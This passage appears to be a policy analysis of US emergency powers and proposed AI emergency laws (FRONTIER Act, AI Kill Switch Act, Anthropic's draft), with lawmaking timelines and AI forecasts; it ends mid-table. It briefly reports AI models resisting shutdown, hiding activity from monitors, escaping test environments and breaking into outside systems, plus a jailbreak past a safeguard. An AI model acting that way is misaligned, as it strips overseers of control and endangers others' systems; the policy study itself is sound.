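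### The National Emergencies Act in practice

The United States has used a mild version of the time-limited model for fifty years. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency, informs Congress and names the statutes he intends to use. The declaration gives him access to more than 130 statutory provisions, including some that affect communications networks and bank accounts. Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Act breaks Rossiter's main rule because the person who gains the powers decides both when the emergency starts and whether to extend it.

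Congress could originally end any emergency with a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional, as the ACLU's *It's Past Time Congress Reined in the President's Emergency Powers* recounts. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, so it usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. The ruling removed the safeguard that the bargain depended on, and Congress has never replaced it.

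EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, counted 51 active emergencies on November 5, 2026. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) reports that on the same day, the official record of Congress carried four emergency renewals, and that the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds.

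Presidents do end emergencies, though often slowly. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists every declaration with its current status. Presidents declared 33 emergencies between November 1979 and September 14, 2001, and ten of these were still in effect in June 2026. New declarations on the same subject had replaced several of the 23 that ended.

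Even the one-year deadline hasn't always worked. President Carter declared a second emergency over Iran in April 1980, and the Brennan Center found no sign that any president had ever ended or renewed it. Another Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 before the government renewed it as if it had never expired.

Export controls are the closest precedent for AI. The statute behind the controls repeatedly expired, and presidents declared emergencies to keep the rules in force. President Bush declared the latest of these emergencies in August 2001. Congress passed a permanent replacement for the statute in 2018, but the emergency was still in effect in 2026. A sunset clause in an AI law could similarly fail to end a restriction if officials could continue it under some other power.

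The total of 51 makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Of the ten emergencies declared before late September 2001 that are still in effect, eight rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets presidents block transactions with foreigners. Most of these eight impose sanctions that few members of Congress want to lift. The old emergencies are therefore better evidence of neglect than of presidents holding on to emergency powers against Congress's wishes.

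When Congress does object, the president's veto usually decides the matter. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the border-wall emergency, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency the next month.

Party leaders can also keep a vote from happening. In August 2025 Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a resolution to end an emergency that Trump had declared over Brazil. The House voted 200 to 198 to set aside a motion to force the resolution out of committee, according to congress.wiki. A resolution to end an AI emergency would probably meet similar resistance from the president's party, whatever the evidence about the model.

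### Reforms proposed in 2026

Nearly all the reformers want to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to keep it. They disagree about how long the president should have first:

- Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden have proposed 72 hours, as Reason reports.
- Braver and Somin would allow 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session. Somin set out the case in November in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026).
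- The National Emergencies Reform Act, which Representative Steve Cohen introduced in 2025, would give each chamber 20 of its working days. It would also end every emergency after five years unless the government renewed it, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill.
- The new ARTICLE ONE Act, which Cohen and Representative Chip Roy introduced in August 2026, would keep the 30-day limit of the earlier version.

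A few days make a large difference with AI. If the 18 days of restrictions on Anthropic's models had rested on an emergency declaration, Braver and Somin's time limit would have forced a vote before the restrictions ended, while a 30-day limit would not have.

Besides setting a deadline, the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) would require Congress to approve the particular powers as well as the emergency, and members could strike individual powers from the list. A committee could hold the resolution for only ten days. The Senate could debate it for up to ten hours, after a short debate on whether to take it up, and the House for up to two hours. Congress could therefore vote on the power-grid order in about two weeks. It would have to vote again each year to renew the emergency.

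If Congress didn't approve an emergency, the president could not declare another one about "the same circumstances" for the rest of the term. That rule would stop a president from extending an emergency by redeclaring it every month, but it isn't clear how it would apply to AI. Suppose Congress declines to keep the power-grid model off the market, and a rival releases a more capable one in the spring. If the two releases count as the same circumstances, the president cannot act on the more dangerous model. If they don't, each new model gives the president another 30 days. Congress could fix this by defining the circumstances as one model and its close variants.

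The annual votes may also become a formality. Israel's parliament can renew the country's state of emergency each year by a simple majority, and when Ackerman wrote in 2004, the emergency had lasted since the country's creation. Partly for this reason, he wanted each renewal to require a larger majority than the last, which none of the four proposals does. Requiring supermajorities might be a mistake for AI, because a fifth of the legislature could then lift a restriction that was still needed. But without them, a president whose party controls Congress could prolong an emergency fairly easily.

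The largest gap in the ARTICLE ONE Act is that emergencies using only IEEPA are exempt and would stay under the current rules. In a press release from Rep. Chip Roy's office (2026), Cohen complained that "An emergency declared during the Carter Administration should not still be in effect." That emergency rests on IEEPA, so the bill would apparently not affect it or most of the other old emergencies on the Brennan Center's list.

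The exemption matters for AI because IEEPA covers dealings with foreign nationals, and cutting off foreign users was enough to take Anthropic's models away from everyone in June. A president might try to use IEEPA the same way to avoid the 30-day vote. Other reformers would close this gap. The Cato Institute has proposed that new IEEPA emergencies expire after 90 days without a vote, and Somin suggests 30 or 60 days.

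Deadlines don't help much if Congress approves whatever the president sends it. In *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers* (2022), GianCarlo Canaparo, then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that procedural checks have limited effect and that Congress should also limit the substance of the powers. The Supreme Court showed that such limits can work when it ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026 that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The president could no longer use that statute to impose them, even though the emergencies behind them could continue.

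Somin would also let courts decide whether sanctions under IEEPA respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat", as the statute requires. Judicial review may be the most useful of the 2026 proposals for the power-grid case, because a judge could order the agency and the company to explain why their tests disagree, while few members of Congress could assess the emergency they were voting on. The judge would quickly need technical help, since a release ten days away leaves little time for an ordinary lawsuit.

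## Bills that would authorise emergency orders against AI models

Under the third position, advance authorisation, Congress would settle most of the argument before an emergency by passing a statute. When the danger appeared, an official could issue an order under that statute within hours, and a court could then check whether the order stayed within the statute's limits.

The idea of emergency powers over AI predates the events of June 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *RTFB*, a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have given a new federal agency emergency powers against imminent AI threats. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills that would grant similar powers, and in October the press published a third, written by Anthropic.

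### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated over several months. According to LawAI, a legal think tank, Obernolte had long wanted a Democratic partner for a bill that would override state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support such a bill. Most of the bill deals with safety plans, audits and incident reports, and section 8 contains the emergency power.

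Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available;
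- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

An order could stop the company from developing the model, using it internally or releasing it. It could also be much narrower, for example by covering only some users or applying only while a particular safeguard is missing.

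The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary could skip both if the danger was too close to allow for them, but would have to explain why in writing. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

Suppose the company receives a provisional order on June 1. It has until June 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, so by July 11 at the latest. At the hearing, the company can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The provisional order lapses on July 16, after 45 days, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which must include written findings of fact and reasons. A final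 order issued on July 11 would last 90 days, until October 9. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts.

The company could ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary would answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to lift it once the company met the order's conditions or the imminent risk had passed.

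The Secretary may choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision, which limits the hearing's independence. No court could review a provisional order until there was a final order, unless the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse on day 45, it seems no court could ever decide whether the evidence had justified it. The Secretary could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

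Four congressional committees would receive each order and its basis within three days. The public would see redacted versions of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but the Secretary wouldn't have to publish a provisional order when issuing it.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block any other attempt. This clause is the bill's main protection against improvised orders. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes it as covering "any federal actor", but it applies only to actions based substantially on that kind of risk. An official who claimed to be acting on a lesser security concern could argue that the older laws were still available.

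### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

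A covered incident must have happened outside structured testing. In one kind, unintended conduct by the AI system kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds, which require no harm, include a system resisting a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding what it is doing from a monitoring program, and pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

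The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, so it could reach a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill sets no expiry date for the order and no conditions for lifting it. A company that missed the 60-day deadline could not seek review under the bill, even if the order stayed in force for years.

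### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text, with an empty findings section and penalty amounts in brackets or left blank. The text never names Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices.

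Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before anyone had to suspend a model. The first suspension would last 45 days. The harm thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, and the risk must be foreseeable and imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who assess the model. The court would also have to consider how much an order would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

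Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. Cimino defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but he accepted that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody uses the power. Both descriptions could be accurate. Anthropic has an interest in making shutdowns difficult, and it also has better evidence than most companies that officials may order one without giving reasons.

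| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | How long | Review | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then 90 days with unlimited renewals | A hearing run by Commerce, then a court once there is a final order | Congress within three days, and the public once the order is final |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | The Secretary of Homeland Security | No expiry date | Reconsideration by the Secretary, or an appeals court within 60 days | A report to Congress with no deadline, and notice to users where practicable |
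| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm | A federal court, at Commerce's request | 45 days at first | The court rules before the company has to stop | Through the court case |

### What would have changed in June 2026?

**Under the FRONTIER Act**, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have cut off Anthropic's models on a Friday evening, but only after determining that they presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The known evidence for that was weak. The jailbreak in Amazon's report fell far short of showing a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Lutnick may have had stronger evidence that he never published, but the Act would have required him to send Congress a statement of it by Monday, June 15.

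Anthropic's best argument was that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could write the same exploit, but it isn't clear whether a hearing officer would have accepted it. The bill counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and help from a widely available Chinese model is arguably public. But a separate exclusion for public information doesn't cover anything that people can get only from another AI model.

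The Act would have most improved the reasons Anthropic received, because even a provisional order must describe the danger, any correction that would remove it, and the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic ended the real dispute partly by training a better classifier, and it might have finished sooner if the order had specified what was needed. The company still wouldn't have reached court under the Act, because the restrictions lasted 18 days, less time than the Secretary would have had to decide the hearing.

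**Under the AI Kill Switch Act**, the Secretary of Homeland Security probably couldn't have acted, because researchers had bypassed a safeguard but no covered incident had occurred. The bill doesn't stop other officials from using other laws, though, so the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to take its evidence to a judge, unless it could have used export controls instead, which is unclear. Based on what is publicly known, it would probably have lost in court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. But Cimino wrote that the court process "doesn't replace" export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, Commerce could have sent the letter without going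 to court.

None of the bills would have done much about the government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include a request. But the clause's remedy is to make the action unenforceable, which a request already is. OpenAI would also have had to sue the officials whose goodwill it was trying to keep.

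### Planned speed in China

China also prepares for AI emergencies in advance, but with far less public consent. Its Emergency Response Law, which the national legislature revised in 2024, divides emergency work into prevention, warning, response and recovery. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new national emergency plan that includes AI security among the risks officials must prepare for. The system grades emergencies into four levels of severity, and the level helps determine which tier of government takes charge.

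This kind of planning covers practical matters that the American bills mostly don't address, such as who takes charge if a model starts attacking hospitals. Chinese officials can also often block a service under their ordinary powers, without treating it as an emergency, because companies must register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before launch.

The legislature that passed the emergency law doesn't face competitive elections, and citizens have little chance to challenge the Party's judgement in court or in the press. Officials sometimes ask for comments on draft AI rules, which gives the process some throughput legitimacy, but its input legitimacy is very weak. Advance planning can therefore make a government faster without making it more accountable. A democracy that copied the drills and the chain of command would still need to establish separately who authorised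 them.

### Vague and late triggers

Emergency powers that apply only after harm has occurred will often come too late. In the power-grid case, the Kill Switch Act would probably give officials no power over the release, because no harm has occurred yet. If the company published the model's weights, a shutdown order issued after the first blackout wouldn't stop copies that people had already downloaded.

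The Kill Switch Act's other triggers would apply earlier, but they are vague. Almost any malfunction could count as pursuing a goal that the developer didn't intend. The exclusion for testing is also open to dispute. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes disclosures by several AI companies that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including during tests. A company could argue that such a break-in doesn't count because it happened during structured testing, and an official could reply that the test stopped being controlled when the model got out. Congress could settle this by covering any test that affects a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to take part.

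The FRONTIER Act can apply before any harm occurs, but it defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that could help someone build a weapon arguably presents a risk today, even if nobody is likely to build the weapon for years. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing. A better definition would require the *harm* to be likely before a normal rule could take effect, or the release to be impossible to reverse.

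The Act could also miss dangerous models. It covers only those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. By the slowest estimate Barnett uses, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today could be trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> in about 18 months. Congress would have to amend the law to cover such models, causing the delay that advance authorisation is supposed to avoid.

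### Deference and delay in court

Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this test generally ask whether the official considered the evidence and explained the decision rationally, and they don't substitute their own view of the danger. They are likely to give the official considerable deference in a national security case. The written findings would still help by making the official's explanation easier for a judge to test.

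Anthropic's draft bill avoids deference but risks delay. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the rule for blocking a model has to be "take it down first and we argue about it later", because some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent. Cimino had compared the draft to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, and that even there a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

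A judge who can hear the government on a Friday night, without the company present, may be nearly as fast as a Secretary. The remaining disagreement is whether officials should have to persuade someone outside the executive before the model goes offline or afterwards. This matters most when the company is about to publish the model's weights, because a single day could determine whether the order comes in time.

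A combination would probably work better than either bill. The Secretary could stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after a week unless a judge reviewed the evidence, without deferring to the Secretary, and agreed to extend it. That would have given Anthropic a ruling by 19 June. The judge would need independent technical advice, and Anthropic's draft is weak here because evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and require them to show that they are independent of the industry.

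### Renewal by habit

Keeping a model offline for two years under the FRONTIER Act would take a provisional order, a final order and seven renewals. The Secretary would have to make and publish a new finding for each renewal. This is a much stronger check than the annual renewals that have kept dozens of American national emergencies in force. But the same Secretary would make each finding, and would have an incentive to keep renewing the order, because lifting it shortly before a disaster would bring blame, while renewing it needlessly would mostly annoy a single company.

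Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. There is a good reason for this rule, since a company could otherwise make a trivial change and release the same dangerous model under a new name. But developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so a 90-day order against a single model could end up covering much of a company's future work.

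Neither of the two introduced bills requires Congress to vote on keeping an order. Both require some form of report to committees, which lets members object but gives them no way to end the order themselves. One remedy would be Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal. A single vote after the first final order would be simpler, and legislators would already have seen the evidence by then.

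### How much would Congress have agreed to?

Advance consent is strongest when legislators know what they are authorising. By that standard, either bill would be a clear improvement on the June letter, which relied on powers written for export control. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers AI models, lists the relevant harms and specifies which activities an order may stop.

Passing the bill could still reflect fairly limited consent to the emergency power, which takes up about 16 of its 74 pages. Some members would vote for the bill mainly because it overrides state laws. They might picture an order that delays a product for six weeks, but Section 8 would also let the Secretary halt a company's research, potentially for years. Few members may have that in mind, and voters would know even less about it.

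Nobody can foresee every use of an emergency power, and a law limited to foreseen cases would be useless in the others. Congress can compensate by limiting how long its consent lasts. Section 8 does not make the power itself expire. If it lapsed after two or three years, a later Congress would have to review the orders officials had issued and decide whether it still agreed. That would be more meaningful consent than the first vote, though the power could expire during a political deadlock, just when officials need it.

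### The bills' prospects

None of the three is law. Obernolte and five original cosponsors proposed his bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a Democratic congressman pressed in August for a September committee session to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But on September 16 the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, wouldn't commit to a date for a vote and said it might not happen until 2027 (Mark, *No AI regulation until next year*, 2026).

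Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Neither bill has passed. Anthropic's draft has no sponsor or bill number. The company promised in October to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, after critics complained that it would stop states from suspending dangerous models.

President Trump's opposition is a further obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that he was still against regulation and that Congress was far from agreement. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Until one becomes law, an official who wants to stop a dangerous model will have to rely on the kinds of powers Commerce used in June.

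## Can ordinary lawmaking finish in time?

Whether a new AI bill could take effect soon enough depends on how long AI laws take and how soon dangerous AI arrives. Existing laws are a reasonable guide to the first, but forecasters disagree by decades about the second.

### How long AI laws have taken

In the table, drafting ends when someone formally proposes a text, and adoption ends when the text gets the last approval it needs. Application is the time from then until companies have to comply.

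| Measure | Drafting | Adoption | Application | Proposal to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 14 months, from a white paper in February 2020 | 37 months, to May 2024 | 14 months for general-purpose models, 42 for stand-alone high-risk systems | 51 and 79 months |
| California SB 1047 | 5 months, from an outline in September 2023 | Under 8 months, ending in a veto in September 2024 | Never | None |
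| California SB 53 | 3 months, from the veto of SB 1047 | Under 9 months, to September 2025 | 3 months | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | No public start date | Over 9 months, to December 2025 | Over 12 months, to January 2027 | 22 months |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Earlier bills, from 2020 on, lapsed in May 2024 | 7 months, to December 2024 | 13 months | 20 months |
| China's generative AI measures | No public start date | 3 months, to July 2023 | 1 month | 4 months |
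| US FRONTIER Act | Several months of negotiation | Pending since July 2026 | None yet | None yet |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | No public start date | Pending since July 2026 | None yet | None yet |

China's measures were by far the fastest, and no legislature voted on them. Its internet regulator and six other government bodies issued them after a month of public comment. The EU was slowest, partly because its Parliament and a large majority of its member governments had to agree on one text. California, New York and South Korea each adopted a law within ten months of proposing it, so a legislature that has a draft and a majority behind it can usually pass a law within a year.

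Lawmakers largely choose how long to wait before a law applies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose fairly similar duties on frontier developers, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, but California gave companies three months to prepare and New York gave them more than a year. Lawmakers can also extend the wait later. *Between Niti and Nyaya* notes that an amending regulation postponed the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. The 29 European experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* largely agreed that whether an AI law stays useful depends more on enforcement than on its technical details, which is a good reason to include the time after a bill passes when measuring how long lawmaking takes.

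The table makes lawmaking look faster than it is, because it mostly lists bills that succeeded. Counting from SB 1047, California needed 23 months to get a frontier AI law into effect. South Korea needed more than five years from its first AI bills. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and by early December neither had sent it to the full House.

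### What takes the time in US rulemaking

A statute often leaves the details to an agency. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how the United States could lawfully restrict dangerous models. They expect courts to require clear authority from Congress before an agency regulates something this economically and politically important, and they think no existing agency has that authority over frontier AI. An agency would therefore have to wait for Congress to pass a law before it could issue binding rules, and writing those rules would take additional time.

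Once the agency has drafted a significant rule, it normally goes through these steps:

1. **White House review.** The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has up to 90 days to examine the draft.
2. **Public comment.** The agency publishes the proposed rule and usually takes comments for 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 for a complex rule.
3. **Replies.** The agency answers the comments and revises the rule, with no general deadline.
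4. **Second White House review.** This can take another 90 days.
5. **Waiting period.** A rule with large economic effects normally can't apply until 60 days after publication.

With a 60-day comment period and both reviews at full length, this adds up to 300 days, even if the agency spends no time writing the rule or reading the comments. In practice those tasks take much of the time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average.

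Once an agency issues a rule, companies can sue. A court may strike down the rule as "arbitrary or capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence, so an agency that expects a lawsuit will spend longer building its case. A court may also suspend the rule while the lawsuit continues. In August 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency finished its Clean Power Plan, which limited emissions from power stations. The Supreme Court suspended it six months later, and it never took effect.

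Mark and Scher worry that AI will change faster than an agency can define what it is regulating. A threshold for dangerous capability that the agency could defend when it drafted a rule may look arbitrary by the time the rule is final. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from White House review, which would save up to 180 days. Cutting this step would probably harm democratic legitimacy less than cutting any other, because it would reduce the president's control over the agency but leave the public's right to comment intact.

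### The good-cause exception

An agency can skip public comment if it finds "good cause", meaning that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It has to publish that finding with a brief explanation. Courts say they read the exception narrowly, but they have sometimes been generous when agencies cited security. Mark and Scher cite a rule on revoking the pilot's licences of people who posed a security risk. The government issued it in 2003, more than a year after the September 11 attacks that prompted it, but an appeals court still accepted that waiting for comments would have been too dangerous.

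The exception also covers cases where advance notice would defeat the purpose of the rule, which may be the best argument for using it on AI. If an agency proposed to restrict publishing the weights of a certain kind of model and took comments for 60 days, any developer who disliked the proposal would have 60 days to publish the weights first.

By skipping public comment, the agency acts faster but loses the chance to hear about its mistakes before they do harm. A hospital that relies on the model may learn about the rule only when the model stops working. The agency can invite comments after the rule takes effect, but officials are usually less willing to change a rule they have already defended. The rule is also easier to challenge in court. In January 2022 the Supreme Court let the government require vaccination for health workers without prior comment, because winter was approaching.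 Three months later a federal judge struck down the mask rule for public transport, partly because health officials had not properly justified skipping comment, although a higher court later vacated that ruling as moot. Both rules responded to the same pandemic, so an agency can't be sure that even an obvious emergency will justify skipping comment.

The good cause exception also doesn't give an agency any power that Congress withheld. Without a statute on frontier models, an agency could use the exception to issue a rule sooner, but the rule would still be invalid.

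### Laws that passed in days

Legislatures can be much faster than any of these agencies. On March 9, 1933, five days after Franklin Roosevelt became president, Congress received, debated and passed the Emergency Banking Act, and he signed it that evening. The House debated it for 40 minutes, and most members had not seen the text. The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill, more than 300 pages long, on March 19, 2020, and it became law six days later. The U.S. Senate passed the CARES Act, which provided about $2 trillion in pandemic relief, by 96 votes to none, and the president signed it eight days after it was introduced in the Senate.

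All three laws responded to harm that everyone could see. Banks had closed across the country in 1933, and in 2020 people were dying in hospitals that voters could see on television. Officials also had material to work from. Treasury staff who had served under Roosevelt's predecessor helped write the banking bill, and British officials had earlier drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. The two American laws mostly helped the people they affected, since banks wanted to reopen and businesses wanted the money. The British law was more coercive because it let officials detain people who might be infectious, but most of its temporary powers had a two-year limit.

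Congress might pass an AI law quickly after a disaster, because it already has draft emergency powers to take up. But an order to withdraw a model would take something valuable from a company and its customers, so they would have reason to oppose it. Before a disaster, people also disagree about whether there is any danger. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Those incidents damaged public trust, but neither Congress nor Parliament passed an AI law within days of them.

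Fast statutes also tend to spend money or grant temporary powers. Permanent regulation has usually taken far longer, even after a catastrophe. Mark and Scher give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created more than two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956. The Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote American financial regulation, passed 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. After a serious AI incident, Congress might order a halt within a week, but it probably couldn't design a good licensing system that quickly.

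Congress can move faster on narrow laws with obvious victims. In 2025 it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in about four months, after an earlier version had lapsed. The act bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and the House vote was 409 to 2. Frontier AI legislation would affect far more money, and its supporters can't yet point to a comparable group of victims.

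### North Carolina's visible first steps

Governments often start with what the executive can do alone. *Between Niti and Nyaya* studied this process in North Carolina by interviewing nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after it released a roadmap in July 2026. It also examined 49 policy documents from 19 states. The study focuses on the state's own AI systems, such as those that might help decide who gets public benefits.

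The executive moved fairly quickly. By August 2025, state agencies had to list their AI systems and notify people those systems might affect. In September the governor ordered every Cabinet agency to set up an oversight team. But by its own terms, the document that requires notice creates no enforceable rights, so someone who never gets a notice can't use it to sue the agency.

Rights of redress were still at the planning stage on September 8, 2026, when the study stopped collecting evidence. The roadmap, which was not binding, recommended a public feedback mechanism by December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027, and staff to handle complaints by December 2027. One council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". Two bills with enforcement provisions had been in committee for about 17 months.

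The study warns that an inventory and a public roadmap may convince people that the state has AI under control before anyone can challenge a decision, a problem it calls "legitimacy before protection." Legislators might then feel less pressure to pass the bills. The study proposes checking whether officials start citing the roadmap as proof of protection or as a reason to wait, which is a fair test. It doesn't claim that this has happened, and the same record fits a government that is doing the easy things first. The researchers interviewed no residents. People who lose benefits already have a general right of appeal, though it is less useful to someone who doesn't know that AI was involved.

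North Carolina passed one binding AI law in this period. The 2024 law made AI-generated sexual images of identifiable minors a crime and let people sue over realistic private images of themselves. Like the federal law on intimate images, it addressed harms with a clear victim and offender. A person who loses benefits because of a faulty program has a harder time showing who did what.

### How soon might powerful AI arrive?

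In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This was one of the earliest dates forecast that year. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their most important evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI. If that's right, Anthropic would make about two years of progress at the old rate while a legislature spent one year passing a bill.

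The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, gave much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the experts put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by the 80% chance of agreement gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

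Part of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI system could take over most AI research years before a panel agreed that it outperformed professionals in every office job. The earlier milestone is more relevant to governments worried about AI speeding up its own development.

Both forecasts have weaknesses. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's estimate. Earlier in the year, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, had moved his median date for AI that replaces human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasts could easily change again, in either direction.

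The survey was partly out of date before it closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. In early May, METR reported that a model had already reached 3.1 hours. The survey also came six months before METR's estimate of faster progress. The experts' long-range dates are therefore probably somewhat too late, although experts who underestimated coding ability weren't necessarily wrong about every other occupation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion and that no group's forecasts seem especially reliable.

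### Which processes would finish?

Suppose a government formally proposes a new AI law in January 2027, and the law takes as long as an earlier one did. The table shows roughly when companies would have to comply, and whether that would be before each of two possible arrival dates for powerful AI.

| Pace | Companies must comply | Before July 2027? | Before 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | May 2027 | Yes | Yes |
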